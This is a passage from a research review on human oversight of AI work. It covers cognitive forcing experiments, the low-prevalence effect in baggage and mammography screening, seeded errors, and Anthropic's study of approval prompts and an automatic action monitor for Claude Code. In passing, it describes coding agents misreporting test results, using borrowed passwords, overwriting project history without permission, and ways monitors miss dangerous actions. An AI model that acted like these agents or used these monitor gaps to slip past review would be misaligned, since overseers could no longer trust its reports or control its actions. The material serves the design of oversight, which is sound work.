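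This would explain why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier experiments mostly used explanations that did not lower *C*. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, people have no more reason to check than before. Their five experiments, with 731 people, support this account. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as showing that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

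The meal experiment fits less well. Checking seems to have taken little effort, because the AI's list of recognised ingredients appeared beside the photograph and omitted the crucial one, but only 8% of answers were right. A missing item may be harder to notice than a wrong one, which would make *q* low. The participants also had little at stake, as they earned a flat fee and only the best performer in each batch received a $3 bonus.

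A forcing function that makes people answer first moves the effort of checking to before the AI's advice appears. They then only have to see whether the two answers match. Everyone has to make this effort, even in the many cases where a check isn't worthwhile. Buçinca and colleagues also see this problem, and suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, such as when the AI is uncertain. But using uncertainty as the trigger would miss errors the AI makes with high confidence.

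### Partial explanations

A designer could also combine the two approaches by giving people a partial explanation that they have to complete. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this on two tasks in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network of points connected by lines that each have a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one.

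Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, showing the complete solution worked even better. This favours the cost-benefit account over the idea that effort is useful in itself. If a full explanation lists the length of every step in a route, a person can check it by adding up a few numbers. Removing some of the steps makes the person think more, but also makes the route harder to check.

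However, a patient person can verify the answers to both tasks on the spot. A full explanation of a judgment call, such as why one source is more reliable than another, may be just as long without giving the reader a way to verify the answer.

### Deadlines, money and feedback

Shaw and Nave changed people's incentives more directly in two follow-ups to their chatbot experiment. They wanted to know what makes people more or less likely to adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender." People again solved trick problems with an optional chatbot that was sometimes wrong.

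In the first follow-up, 228 people had 30 seconds for each problem and 257 had no time limit. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers at nearly the same rate with the deadline (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), although a deadline should discourage checking. The deadline had a larger effect on how often they followed its right answers, which fell from 80.3% to 67.4%. Some of that drop may come from people who ran out of time, and the difference between the two effects was not reliable.

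So there is little sign that hurrying made people more gullible, perhaps because they were checking so little already, but it did make them worse at the problems. Without the chatbot, accuracy on a single problem fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. When all of Shaw and Nave's experiments were pooled, the share of wrong chatbot answers that people replaced with the right one fell by about 12 percentage points under the deadline, to 6.2%. Hurried people may reject bad advice but not have time to find a better answer.

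The effect was much larger in the second follow-up, which had 450 participants. Half of them earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately after each problem whether they had got it right. The others received neither payment for accuracy nor feedback.

| When people consulted the chatbot | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected its wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
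| Rejected its right answers | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| *d′*, calculated from these rates | about 0.3 | about 1.2 |

People became more willing both to reject bad answers and to accept good ones, so a general rise in suspicion cannot explain the result. Few interventions in this literature have such clear evidence that they help people tell good answers from bad ones. But people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

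Shaw and Nave always gave the money and the feedback together, so their experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Isler and Yilmaz paid a similar amount for each right answer but gave no feedback, and the payment raised scores only slightly. That suggests the feedback mattered more. It would have taught people within a few problems that the chatbot made mistakes and that the obvious answer was often wrong. In terms of the inequality, it corrected their estimate of *p*. It also improved their own reasoning, since accuracy on a problem without the chatbot was 64.2% in the group given money and feedback and 42.4% in the other.

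Reviewers of real work seldom get feedback like this, because nobody knows the right answer yet. If they approve faulty work, they may find out months later or never. They also can't rely on their own confidence to judge how well they are doing. In Shaw and Nave's original experiment, people with the chatbot were more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. In the second follow-up, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to give right or wrong answers.

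### Questions about a plan

All these tasks have short answers. For longer work, many AI systems now write a plan before they start, and users can approve it as carelessly as anything else. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews, in which the AI produced a plan and a draft. Three groups had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. The first group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, the second had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and the third had to do both. A control group got no questions.

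The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load. Asking both sets of questions did not help further and may have done harm. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, another case of people misjudging what improves their work.

One plausible reason for the difference is that a plan's assumptions concern things the user knows and the AI doesn't, such as who will read the report. A user who sees that the plan wrongly assumes an expert audience can object immediately. Working out what would happen if the third step changed makes the user think, but it may not help them judge whether that step is right.

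Ghosh and colleagues say the meal experiment required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of Buçinca and colleagues' three designs did that. The designs changed only the timing of the advice, so their success is not evidence for asking people to criticise it.

### Warnings that demand a reply

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a browser tool that watches a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user when the chatbot seems to be manipulating them, for example through flattery or by favouring a brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to manipulate them in these ways. Without the tool, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A plain warning at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7%.

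When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other figures. The sample was small, with the 150 people split among five groups, so the written response may have been harmless, but there was no sign that it added any benefit. Explaining the tricks beforehand, with or without a required response, did not reliably help either.

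Participants could also flag messages they found manipulative, but 80% never did. The plain warning changed what people did but didn't make them better at flagging manipulation. Since the analysis covers only manipulative recommendations, the warning could have worked by making people less willing to follow the chatbot's suggestions in general.

### People who work around the friction

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six deliberately inconvenient chatbots and had 24 people write a short paragraph with each. The first rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words. The second asked users to draft their own response before it would reply. The third blurred its answer unless the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard, and the fourth hid its answer after 15 seconds. The fifth gave its answer one sentence at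 a time, and the sixth replied only with questions.

With an ordinary chatbot, people took 3.15 minutes to write a paragraph. The 20-word minimum added 3.41 minutes and the questions added 2.96. With all six designs, people took longer on average than they did without AI. Chen and Gero did not measure whether people accepted wrong advice, so the experiment provides no evidence about overreliance.

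Participants also found ways around the rules. One reached the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another by pasting the chatbot's earlier text back into the prompt. A reviewer who has to fill in a box before approving an agent's work could do the same, or could have an AI write the text.

Some of the effort went into the task. People remembered more of their own paragraph after using most of these designs, and the chatbot that only asked questions raised average recall from 38% to 78%. But some participants said the interface distracted them. One who kept losing sight of the answer was thinking about how to cope with "this sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas. Asking people to draft a response first increased frustration the least, but it was the only design that did not improve recall.

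### Earning the AI's help

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to avoid pointless delay by ending the friction once the person had done some thinking. In their Engage-to-Unlock design, people wrote an essay on the four-day working week with an assistant that would discuss the topic but not write any of the essay. Once a classifier found that the draft contained a position and at least one supporting argument, they could switch to a mode that wrote text for them. Another group had an ordinary chatbot from the start.

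Then, without AI help, everyone judged eight AI-written passages based on the same sources. Four passages were sound, and four misreported the evidence or drew an unsupported conclusion. This second task is unusually close to reviewing finished work. Because half the passages were sound, people could not do well by rejecting everything.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing | 23.3 minutes | 28.0 minutes |
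| Time spent judging passages | 22.2 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| Flawed passages detected | 49% | 49% |
| Detected flaws given the right type | 78% | 90% |
| Flawed passages detected and given the right type | 38% | 44% |

The detection rates can be calculated from the other two percentages. People who had to think first found no more of the flaws, but they judged the passages almost five minutes faster and were better at identifying the kind of flaw they had found. The last row is the fairest measure of diagnosis because it counts every flawed passage, and it shows no reliable difference. Overall accuracy, which includes sound passages, did not differ reliably either.

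Su and colleagues suggest that the extra writing time let people understand the sources, which later made the passages quicker to judge. This is plausible, and it would mean the friction added little time overall. To test whether a delay alone would have the same effect, they recruited another 94 people and unlocked the writing mode for each after the same delay as for someone in the first group. The comparison was flawed, because the mode never unlocked for 34 of the 94, in 14 cases because a timer stopped working after 20 minutes. The whole group also joined the study later instead of being randomly assigned along with the rest.

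The delayed group detected about 53% of the flaws and fully diagnosed about 45%. They took nearly three minutes longer than the Engage-to-Unlock group to judge the passages. Making people engage may therefore have saved time compared with a plain delay, but nothing suggests it helped them catch more errors.

### Comparing the designs

The table sets these interventions side by side. A dash marks an outcome for which the discussion above has no figure.

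| Intervention | What the person must do | Added time | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing designs on meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | Answer first, wait for the advice, or click to see it | 30 s for the wait, – for the others | Followed 48% instead of 64% on the first choice | Followed about 67% instead of 72%, by calculation |
| Partial explanation (De Jong and colleagues) | Complete the explanation | – | Less reliance than with no explanation, more than with a full one | – |
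| Pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | Nothing extra | – | Followed 58% instead of 80% | Followed 92% instead of 88% |
| 30-second deadline (Shaw and Nave) | Answer quickly | None | Followed 72% instead of 75% | Followed 67% instead of 80% |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Answer before reviewing the draft | – | Less overreliance | – |
| Warning with a written reply (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Respond to the warning | – | Followed 63% instead of 72%, not reliable | – |
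| Chatbot frictions (Chen and Gero) | Write more, hold keys, answer questions and so on | Up to 3.4 minutes on a 3-minute task | Not measured | Not measured |
| Engage-to-Unlock (Su and colleagues) | Write a position and an argument first | 4.8 minutes more writing, 4.8 fewer judging | Flaws detected in later passages unchanged at 49% | No reliable change in overall accuracy |

The gaps in the last column make it hard to choose between these designs, because only a few of the experiments can rule out that people simply became more suspicious of AI advice in general.

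### What the person is expected to add

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, questioned this approach in a 2022 post on the Statistical Modeling blog. Hullman was disappointed by such results and asked whether interrupting people is really all it takes. Hullman accepts that the effects can be real, and even large compared with those of alternatives. But "stop and think" seems to Hullman a limited lesson, because the harder cases are those where people already reason deliberately but are misled by their beliefs.

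This argument extends to an objection against forcing functions introduced without explaining what the person is supposed to add. Someone who pauses over advice can improve on it only if they know or can see something the AI missed, so *q* in the inequality above has to be well above zero.

The experiments support fairly well the idea that forcing people to think helps more when they can spot the AI's error themselves. In the meal experiment, people could see the bread or rice that the AI had overlooked, and nearly half of them chose correctly without help, so forcing them to think could help them use what they already knew. Vejandla and colleagues (2026), in a *Scientific Reports* paper on mental health emergencies, tested three forcing designs on 373 people who were judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that the designs failed to reduce the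 bias that came from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. These cases had no comparable visible evidence of the AI's error. People who think longer about whether a stranger will become violent rely mainly on their own assumptions, which may be biased in the same direction as the AI.

The two studies are very different, so other explanations are possible. But the same explanation fits Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, where questions about assumptions produced better results, since those questions directed people to something they could plausibly know.

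Su and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the objection. Their participants did have something to add, because they had spent half an hour with the sources and the design ensured they had formed a view. They still detected no more flaws than people who had used an ordinary chatbot. Knowing the material may be necessary but not enough, or both groups may have learned about as much from the sources as they needed to assess the passages.

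A comment under Hullman's post, apparently also by Hullman, usefully suggests using simple interruptions as a baseline for cleverer designs, because their effect shows how much of a problem is due to inattention. Hardly anyone has done this. Ghosh and colleagues compared their questions with no interruption, so part of the benefit could come from the pause. Buçinca and colleagues included a plain wait among their designs, and it was not reliably worse than the design that made people commit to an answer.

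Before adding steps that slow reviewers down, a designer could also measure how much those steps might help. One group of reviewers would get the raw record of an agent's work without the agent's conclusion, and another would get both. If the first group finds many more faults, as people without AI did in the meal experiment, seeing the conclusion is causing reviewers to miss faults, and withholding it should help. If both groups miss the same faults, making reviewers think for longer before they approve is unlikely to change much.

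## Studies of professionals and computer users who look for rare errors

The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, and half of the passages Su and colleagues used had flaws. Errors in real work can be much rarer. A reviewer might find two bad transcripts in 200, and after reading enough good ones, they come to expect every transcript to be good. Radiologists and airport screeners have long worked under these conditions, so there is a good deal of evidence on how the rarity of errors affects people.

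### The prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. When tools were rarest, people gave up on a picture in less time than they usually needed to find a tool.

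Experts also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the session also differed in other ways, such as having no patients to call back.

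The rarity of each kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if one agent transcript in twenty has a fault, the faults can be of many different kinds, so an auditor may almost never encounter a particular one, such as a borrowed password or an invented figure.

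### Stopping early or demanding more evidence

Rarity could make people miss a target either because they stop looking sooner or because they demand more evidence before reporting what they see. For example, an auditor might stop before opening the step where the agent used someone else's password, or might open it, feel slightly uneasy and decide that the agent probably had permission.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, while *d′* hardly changed. This favours the explanation that people become less willing to report a target, but it doesn't rule out early stopping, because people who stop early also report fewer targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found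 that people look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare, so early stopping plays some part, though perhaps not in every task. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it for moving displays.

Some misses are slips of the hand. People who have answered "no" fifty times in a row may press the key again before they can stop themselves, and they catch some of these mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last answer. But speed can't explain all the errors. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes an experiment in which 98% of the bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, as expected if their threshold for answering "yes" had dropped, but they did not answer "yes" any faster.

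Radiologists also make both kinds of mistake. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes the traditional division of their misses into three roughly equal groups: targets they never looked at, targets they glanced at for less than about half a second, and targets they studied but did not report. An interface that made them look at every part of the image would directly address only the first group.

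Demanding more evidence for rare targets is partly sensible. If a share *p* of items are faulty, signal detection theory recommends rejecting an item only when the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a faulty item than from a sound one:

$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the ratio is 1 when half the items are faulty and 99 when one in a hundred is. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the ratio for one fault in a hundred falls back to 1. A threshold that rises with rarity is therefore a problem in screening, where misses tend to be far more harmful than false alarms. The same may be true when people oversee an agent with access to a company's database.

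### When feedback makes things worse

Telling people after every item whether they were right made the shift in threshold larger, by about one standard deviation in Caruso and colleagues' analysis. Nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Several studies that gave no feedback found little or no shift, including one on road hazards and one in which both novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. In some classification tasks without feedback, the threshold shifted the other way, and people began to count more borderline items as targets.

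This result can be reconciled with Shaw and Nave's finding that participants became much better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers when they got money and feedback. Their chatbot was wrong about half the time, so participants learned from the feedback that errors were common. If only one transcript in a hundred had a fault, a reviewer who got accurate feedback after every transcript would mostly learn that approving is safe.

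The true effects are probably smaller than these averages. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of about 140 eligible results because the others lacked the necessary data. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts in threshold.

Some researchers have falsely told people that they missed targets that were never there. This makes people more willing to report targets, but in one mammography task, exaggerating the misses made them too willing to report them. Auditors who discovered such a deception would presumably stop believing the feedback.

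### Attempts to reduce the effect

Most remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that did, such as filming people as they search, showing them which parts of the display they haven't looked at, and making them wait before they can answer. However, Caruso and colleagues cite a study in which a forced delay reduced the shift. Evidence on having two people search is mixed.

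The effect disappeared when people were asked to pick the item that looked most like a target instead of saying whether a target was present. But this method makes people pick an item even when the display has no target, and the effect came back when they then had to decide whether the item was really a target. If an interface asked auditors to name the most doubtful step in a transcript, they might therefore find the right step and still approve the work.

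Interrupting the search with short runs of frequent targets has worked better. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only this one, which also gave people feedback during the runs, helped them find more rare targets. It also increased false alarms, so part of the gain came from a lower threshold for reporting a target. The change lasted into the following stretch of rare targets, but this doesn't show that it would last until the next day.

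### Seeded errors in the laboratory

Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L-shaped figures, with a T in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped people find more of the targets in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so people seem to have become better at telling whether a T was present, although there were too few false alarms for the researchers to calculate *d′*.

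Their second experiment shows the main limit of the method. People looked for either a T or an O. When every seeded target was a T, they found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os. The reverse happened when every seeded target was an O. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because people looked first at items that resembled the target researchers had seeded most often, while still inspecting about as many items as before (16.8 against 16.5 on empty displays).

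Seeds also worked without feedback in the fourth experiment, probably because they made targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback because the group that received it found more targets overall. But that group's advantage was not reliably larger in the block with seeds than in the block without them, so the group may have contained better searchers.

The experiments used many seeds. In the first, one display in six was a seed, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. An audit team that copied this would spend a sixth of its reviews on planted work. Many participants did the block with seeds first and the block without them second, but Becker and colleagues do not report whether the gain carried over to the second block.

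### Seeded errors at airports

Airports already seed errors through threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately afterwards that the threat was artificial. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, puts the usual rate at 1–4% of bags. Airports use the system to keep screeners alert and to identify those who need more training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, but a comparison between airports can't show that the inserted images caused the difference.

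Buser tested whether these scores reflect how well screeners detect real items, using 1.2 million projected threats and 1,194 covert tests at one airport. In a covert test, someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79.5% of these items, and those who did better on projected threats also did better on the covert tests. A reasonably reliable score required about 100 projected threats per screener. A reviewer who saw one seeded transcript a week would need about two years to reach 100. The score also counts only hits, so a screener can raise it by rejecting more bags.

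Screeners may also learn to recognise the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% had a visible artefact or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where no one would hide it. These problems affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected into bags.

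Planted faults in transcripts could have similar defects. If someone edits one line to say that a test passed, later steps may still refer to the failure, and auditors could learn to look for clumsy edits. Reusing real faults from agents would avoid this, but Becker and colleagues' results suggest that auditors might still get better only at finding the kinds of fault they had been shown.

### Screeners over an hour

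Buser also gave 71 professional screeners an hour-long test twice, once with threats in half the bags and once with threats in an eighth. They caught fewer threats and raised fewer false alarms when threats were rarer. Although Buser had told them the rate in advance, the difference in false alarms grew from the first 20 minutes to the second, and their threshold then held steady. Screeners apparently adjusted fully to the rate only after experiencing it, so telling auditors how many transcripts are faulty may not keep their threshold steady for long.

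On the usual measure, *d′*, the screeners seemed to get better at detection when threats were rare, which is implausible. The likelier explanation is that *d′* wrongly assumes the same spread of suspicion for bags with and without threats. Buser estimated that the spread for harmless bags was only 0.65 times as large, and used a measure that allows for this:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl[z(\text{hit rate}) - s \times z(\text{false-alarm rate})\bigr]$$

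Here *s* is the ratio of the two spreads. In the earlier example of a warning that raised hits from 30% to 45% and false alarms from 5% to 20%, *d′* fell from 1.12 to 0.72. With *s* at 0.65, *d*ₐ falls from about 0.65 to 0.50, so the reviewers still get worse, but by less. Nobody knows the right value of *s* for transcripts, so an oversight study should estimate it from graded ratings of suspicion.

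The screeners did not get worse at telling targets from non-targets over the hour. In a field study at an airport, detection fell with time only when screeners viewed many images per minute. Shorter shifts may therefore help auditors less than having fewer items to review per minute.

### Checklists and cognitive forcing in medicine

Diagnosis resembles reading a transcript more than finding a target does, because doctors must work out what is wrong with a patient, often from a verbal history. Some medical educators blame many diagnostic errors on hasty, intuitive judgment. They recommend checklists, diagnostic time-outs (planned pauses to reconsider a diagnosis) and training in cognitive forcing, which teaches doctors to recognise a common bias and apply a rule to counter it.

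Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested such training on medical students during an emergency medicine rotation. One bias it targeted was the tendency to stop after finding a first diagnosis when the patient has a second. Trained students were no more likely than the others to look for the second diagnosis. The researchers assigned students by rotation schedule instead of individually at random, but nothing in the results suggests that this hid a benefit.

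Geoffrey Norman and colleagues argue in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2017) that missing knowledge causes more diagnostic errors than haste does. In an earlier trial by the same group, residents told to be careful and thorough took longer than those told to work quickly, but were no more accurate. This result matches what Isler and Yilmaz found with forced waits.

In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022) pooled trials of checklists and other reasoning aids and found a small average improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations. Checklists differ, however. One may ask whether the doctor has considered alternatives, while another lists the conditions that can cause chest pain, which supplies knowledge the doctor may lack. For an auditor, the equivalent of the second kind would be a list of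 ways agents have misreported test results, which seems more promising than a reminder to keep an open mind.

A list can also narrow a search. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for small white nodules in lung scans, and only four reported a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. An auditor working down a list of known faults could likewise overlook a very strange fault that isn't on the list.

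### Security warnings

Computer users encounter security warnings far more often than attacks, and they learn to ignore the warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they viewed repeated security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second viewing, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

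In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed for three weeks how people responded to permission warnings when installing apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, though the decline was slower when the warnings changed in appearance. A brain scan can't show whether people make worse decisions in this way. Refusals also decline during sessions with coding agents, but habituation is only one possible reason.

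Requiring an action can help if the action involves the important information. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had people repeatedly dismiss the same dialog box, then changed its key text. People who had to swipe across that text or type it out were more likely to notice the change than people who could just click. An approval prompt could similarly ask the user to type the name of the folder that the agent would delete. The user would still need to know whether the folder matters.

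Field data show how much the type of warning matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a website's security certificate, the figures were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Both browsers have since changed their warnings, so these rates are out of date. Not every click was an error, because certificate warnings often appeared on harmless sites. Like the overreliance rate, a bypass rate means little unless we know how many of the warnings were correct.

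### How these settings compare with transcript review

| Setting | How rare faults are | Feedback | Material | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage screening | Real weapons and bombs are very rare | Immediate for projected threats, scarce for real ones | Images | Trained screeners |
| Breast screening | 3 or 4 cancers per 1,000 women | Late, and often absent for misses | Images | Radiologists |
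| Medical diagnosis | Most patients have some condition to find | Often late or absent | Histories, examinations and test results | Doctors and students |
| Browser warnings | Real attacks are rare, and many certificate warnings are false alarms | Little, as harm may appear later or never | A few lines of text | Anyone |
| Transcript review | Varies with the agent and the task | Usually late or absent | Long text, sometimes with screenshots | Anyone from engineers to ordinary users |

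Transcript review resembles breast screening in that errors are rare and feedback is poor, but a transcript is more like a medical history. A screener can notice a gun by its shape, whereas a false statement that a test passed looks exactly like a true one. An auditor can recognise it only by comparing it with the test's output, so seeded transcripts would have to train auditors to make that comparison. Researchers could find out whether this training helps with other kinds of error by planting only false test reports for some weeks, then measuring whether auditors also catch more invented figures and whether they reject more sound work.

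## Records and tests of approval prompts in coding agents

Researchers can also plant faults in approval prompts. Anthropic published such a test for its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2026. It has also published figures on how people answer these prompts in ordinary work.

### What the person sees

A coding agent does much of its work through shell commands, which are typed instructions to run a program or to move or delete files. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. It reads files in the project folder without asking. The user sees the proposed command and allows or refuses it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a third answer, "Yes, and don't ask again".

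Even a short command can be hard to judge. `rm -rf dist/` usually deletes a folder of files that the agent can rebuild in a minute, while `rm -rf /` tries to delete everything on the computer. With other commands, the prompt doesn't show the dangerous part. `npm run analyze` runs whatever instructions the project stores under the name "analyze", and the agent may have edited those instructions ten minutes earlier.

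Users can also ask for a plan before the work starts, and edit, approve or reject it as a whole before anything changes.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many people click through without reading.

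That may well be true, but an approval rate can't establish it. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Real users refuse about 30 in 1,000, far more than necessary, and could still miss the dangerous one.

The gap between commands and plans has other possible explanations. A plan comes up once per task, while a developer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, so people have more time to read each plan. Plans also cover the matters that users care about most. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to estimate who made each decision in about 400,000 sessions. By this estimate, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) likewise says that users most want to exercise judgment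 over the general strategy.

People may also reject a sound plan, for example because they prefer another database or because the plan made them realise they had asked for the wrong thing. A 39% rejection rate could therefore include very few caught errors. To find out whether people review plans better than commands, researchers would have to plant known faults in both at the same rate.

People who push back on plans may not be judging them independently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, but the random assignment means that it can't be explained by the agent recommending better options.

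The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts that people see. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. The most impatient users may have switched the prompts off and so be missing from the approval rate.

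### One dangerous command in each session

For its controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

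Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
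| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Using both together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. Habituation, as seen with security warnings, would explain this. But fast clickers also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more people who were already careless. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, which makes the two explanations hard to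 separate.

It also does not give the number of safe commands that testers refused, so nobody can calculate their *d′* directly. If they refused 3% of safe commands, as ordinary users do, their *d′* would be about 0.8. The fall from 17% to 5% could mean that they became worse at recognising danger, or only that they became less willing to refuse anything. If refusals of safe commands also fell, from 3% to about 0.5% over the session, their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones would not have changed, though the dangerous commands they approved would still have run.

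### How far to trust the result

The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which would tend to make them more careful. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the study gives a fairly precise rate for the group but can't identify people who are reliably good at catching such commands. Buser needed about 100 projected threats per airport screener to identify reliably good screeners.

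A bigger concern is that Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and published the result to justify making auto mode the default. Anthropic does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. In a blog post with the same title as the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the automatic check is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about attacks that hide instructions in web pages and files.

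The 89% also has to be compared with how often the check blocks safe commands. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 of its employees' ordinary actions, and it blocked 0.4% of them. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it missed 17%. In the missed cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to tidy up proposed code changes did not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

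This check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations of those actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to cause a bad decision, and found that the check performed worse when it was given both the explanations and the output of the agent's tools.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier projects, so this evidence is much weaker than that from the controlled study.

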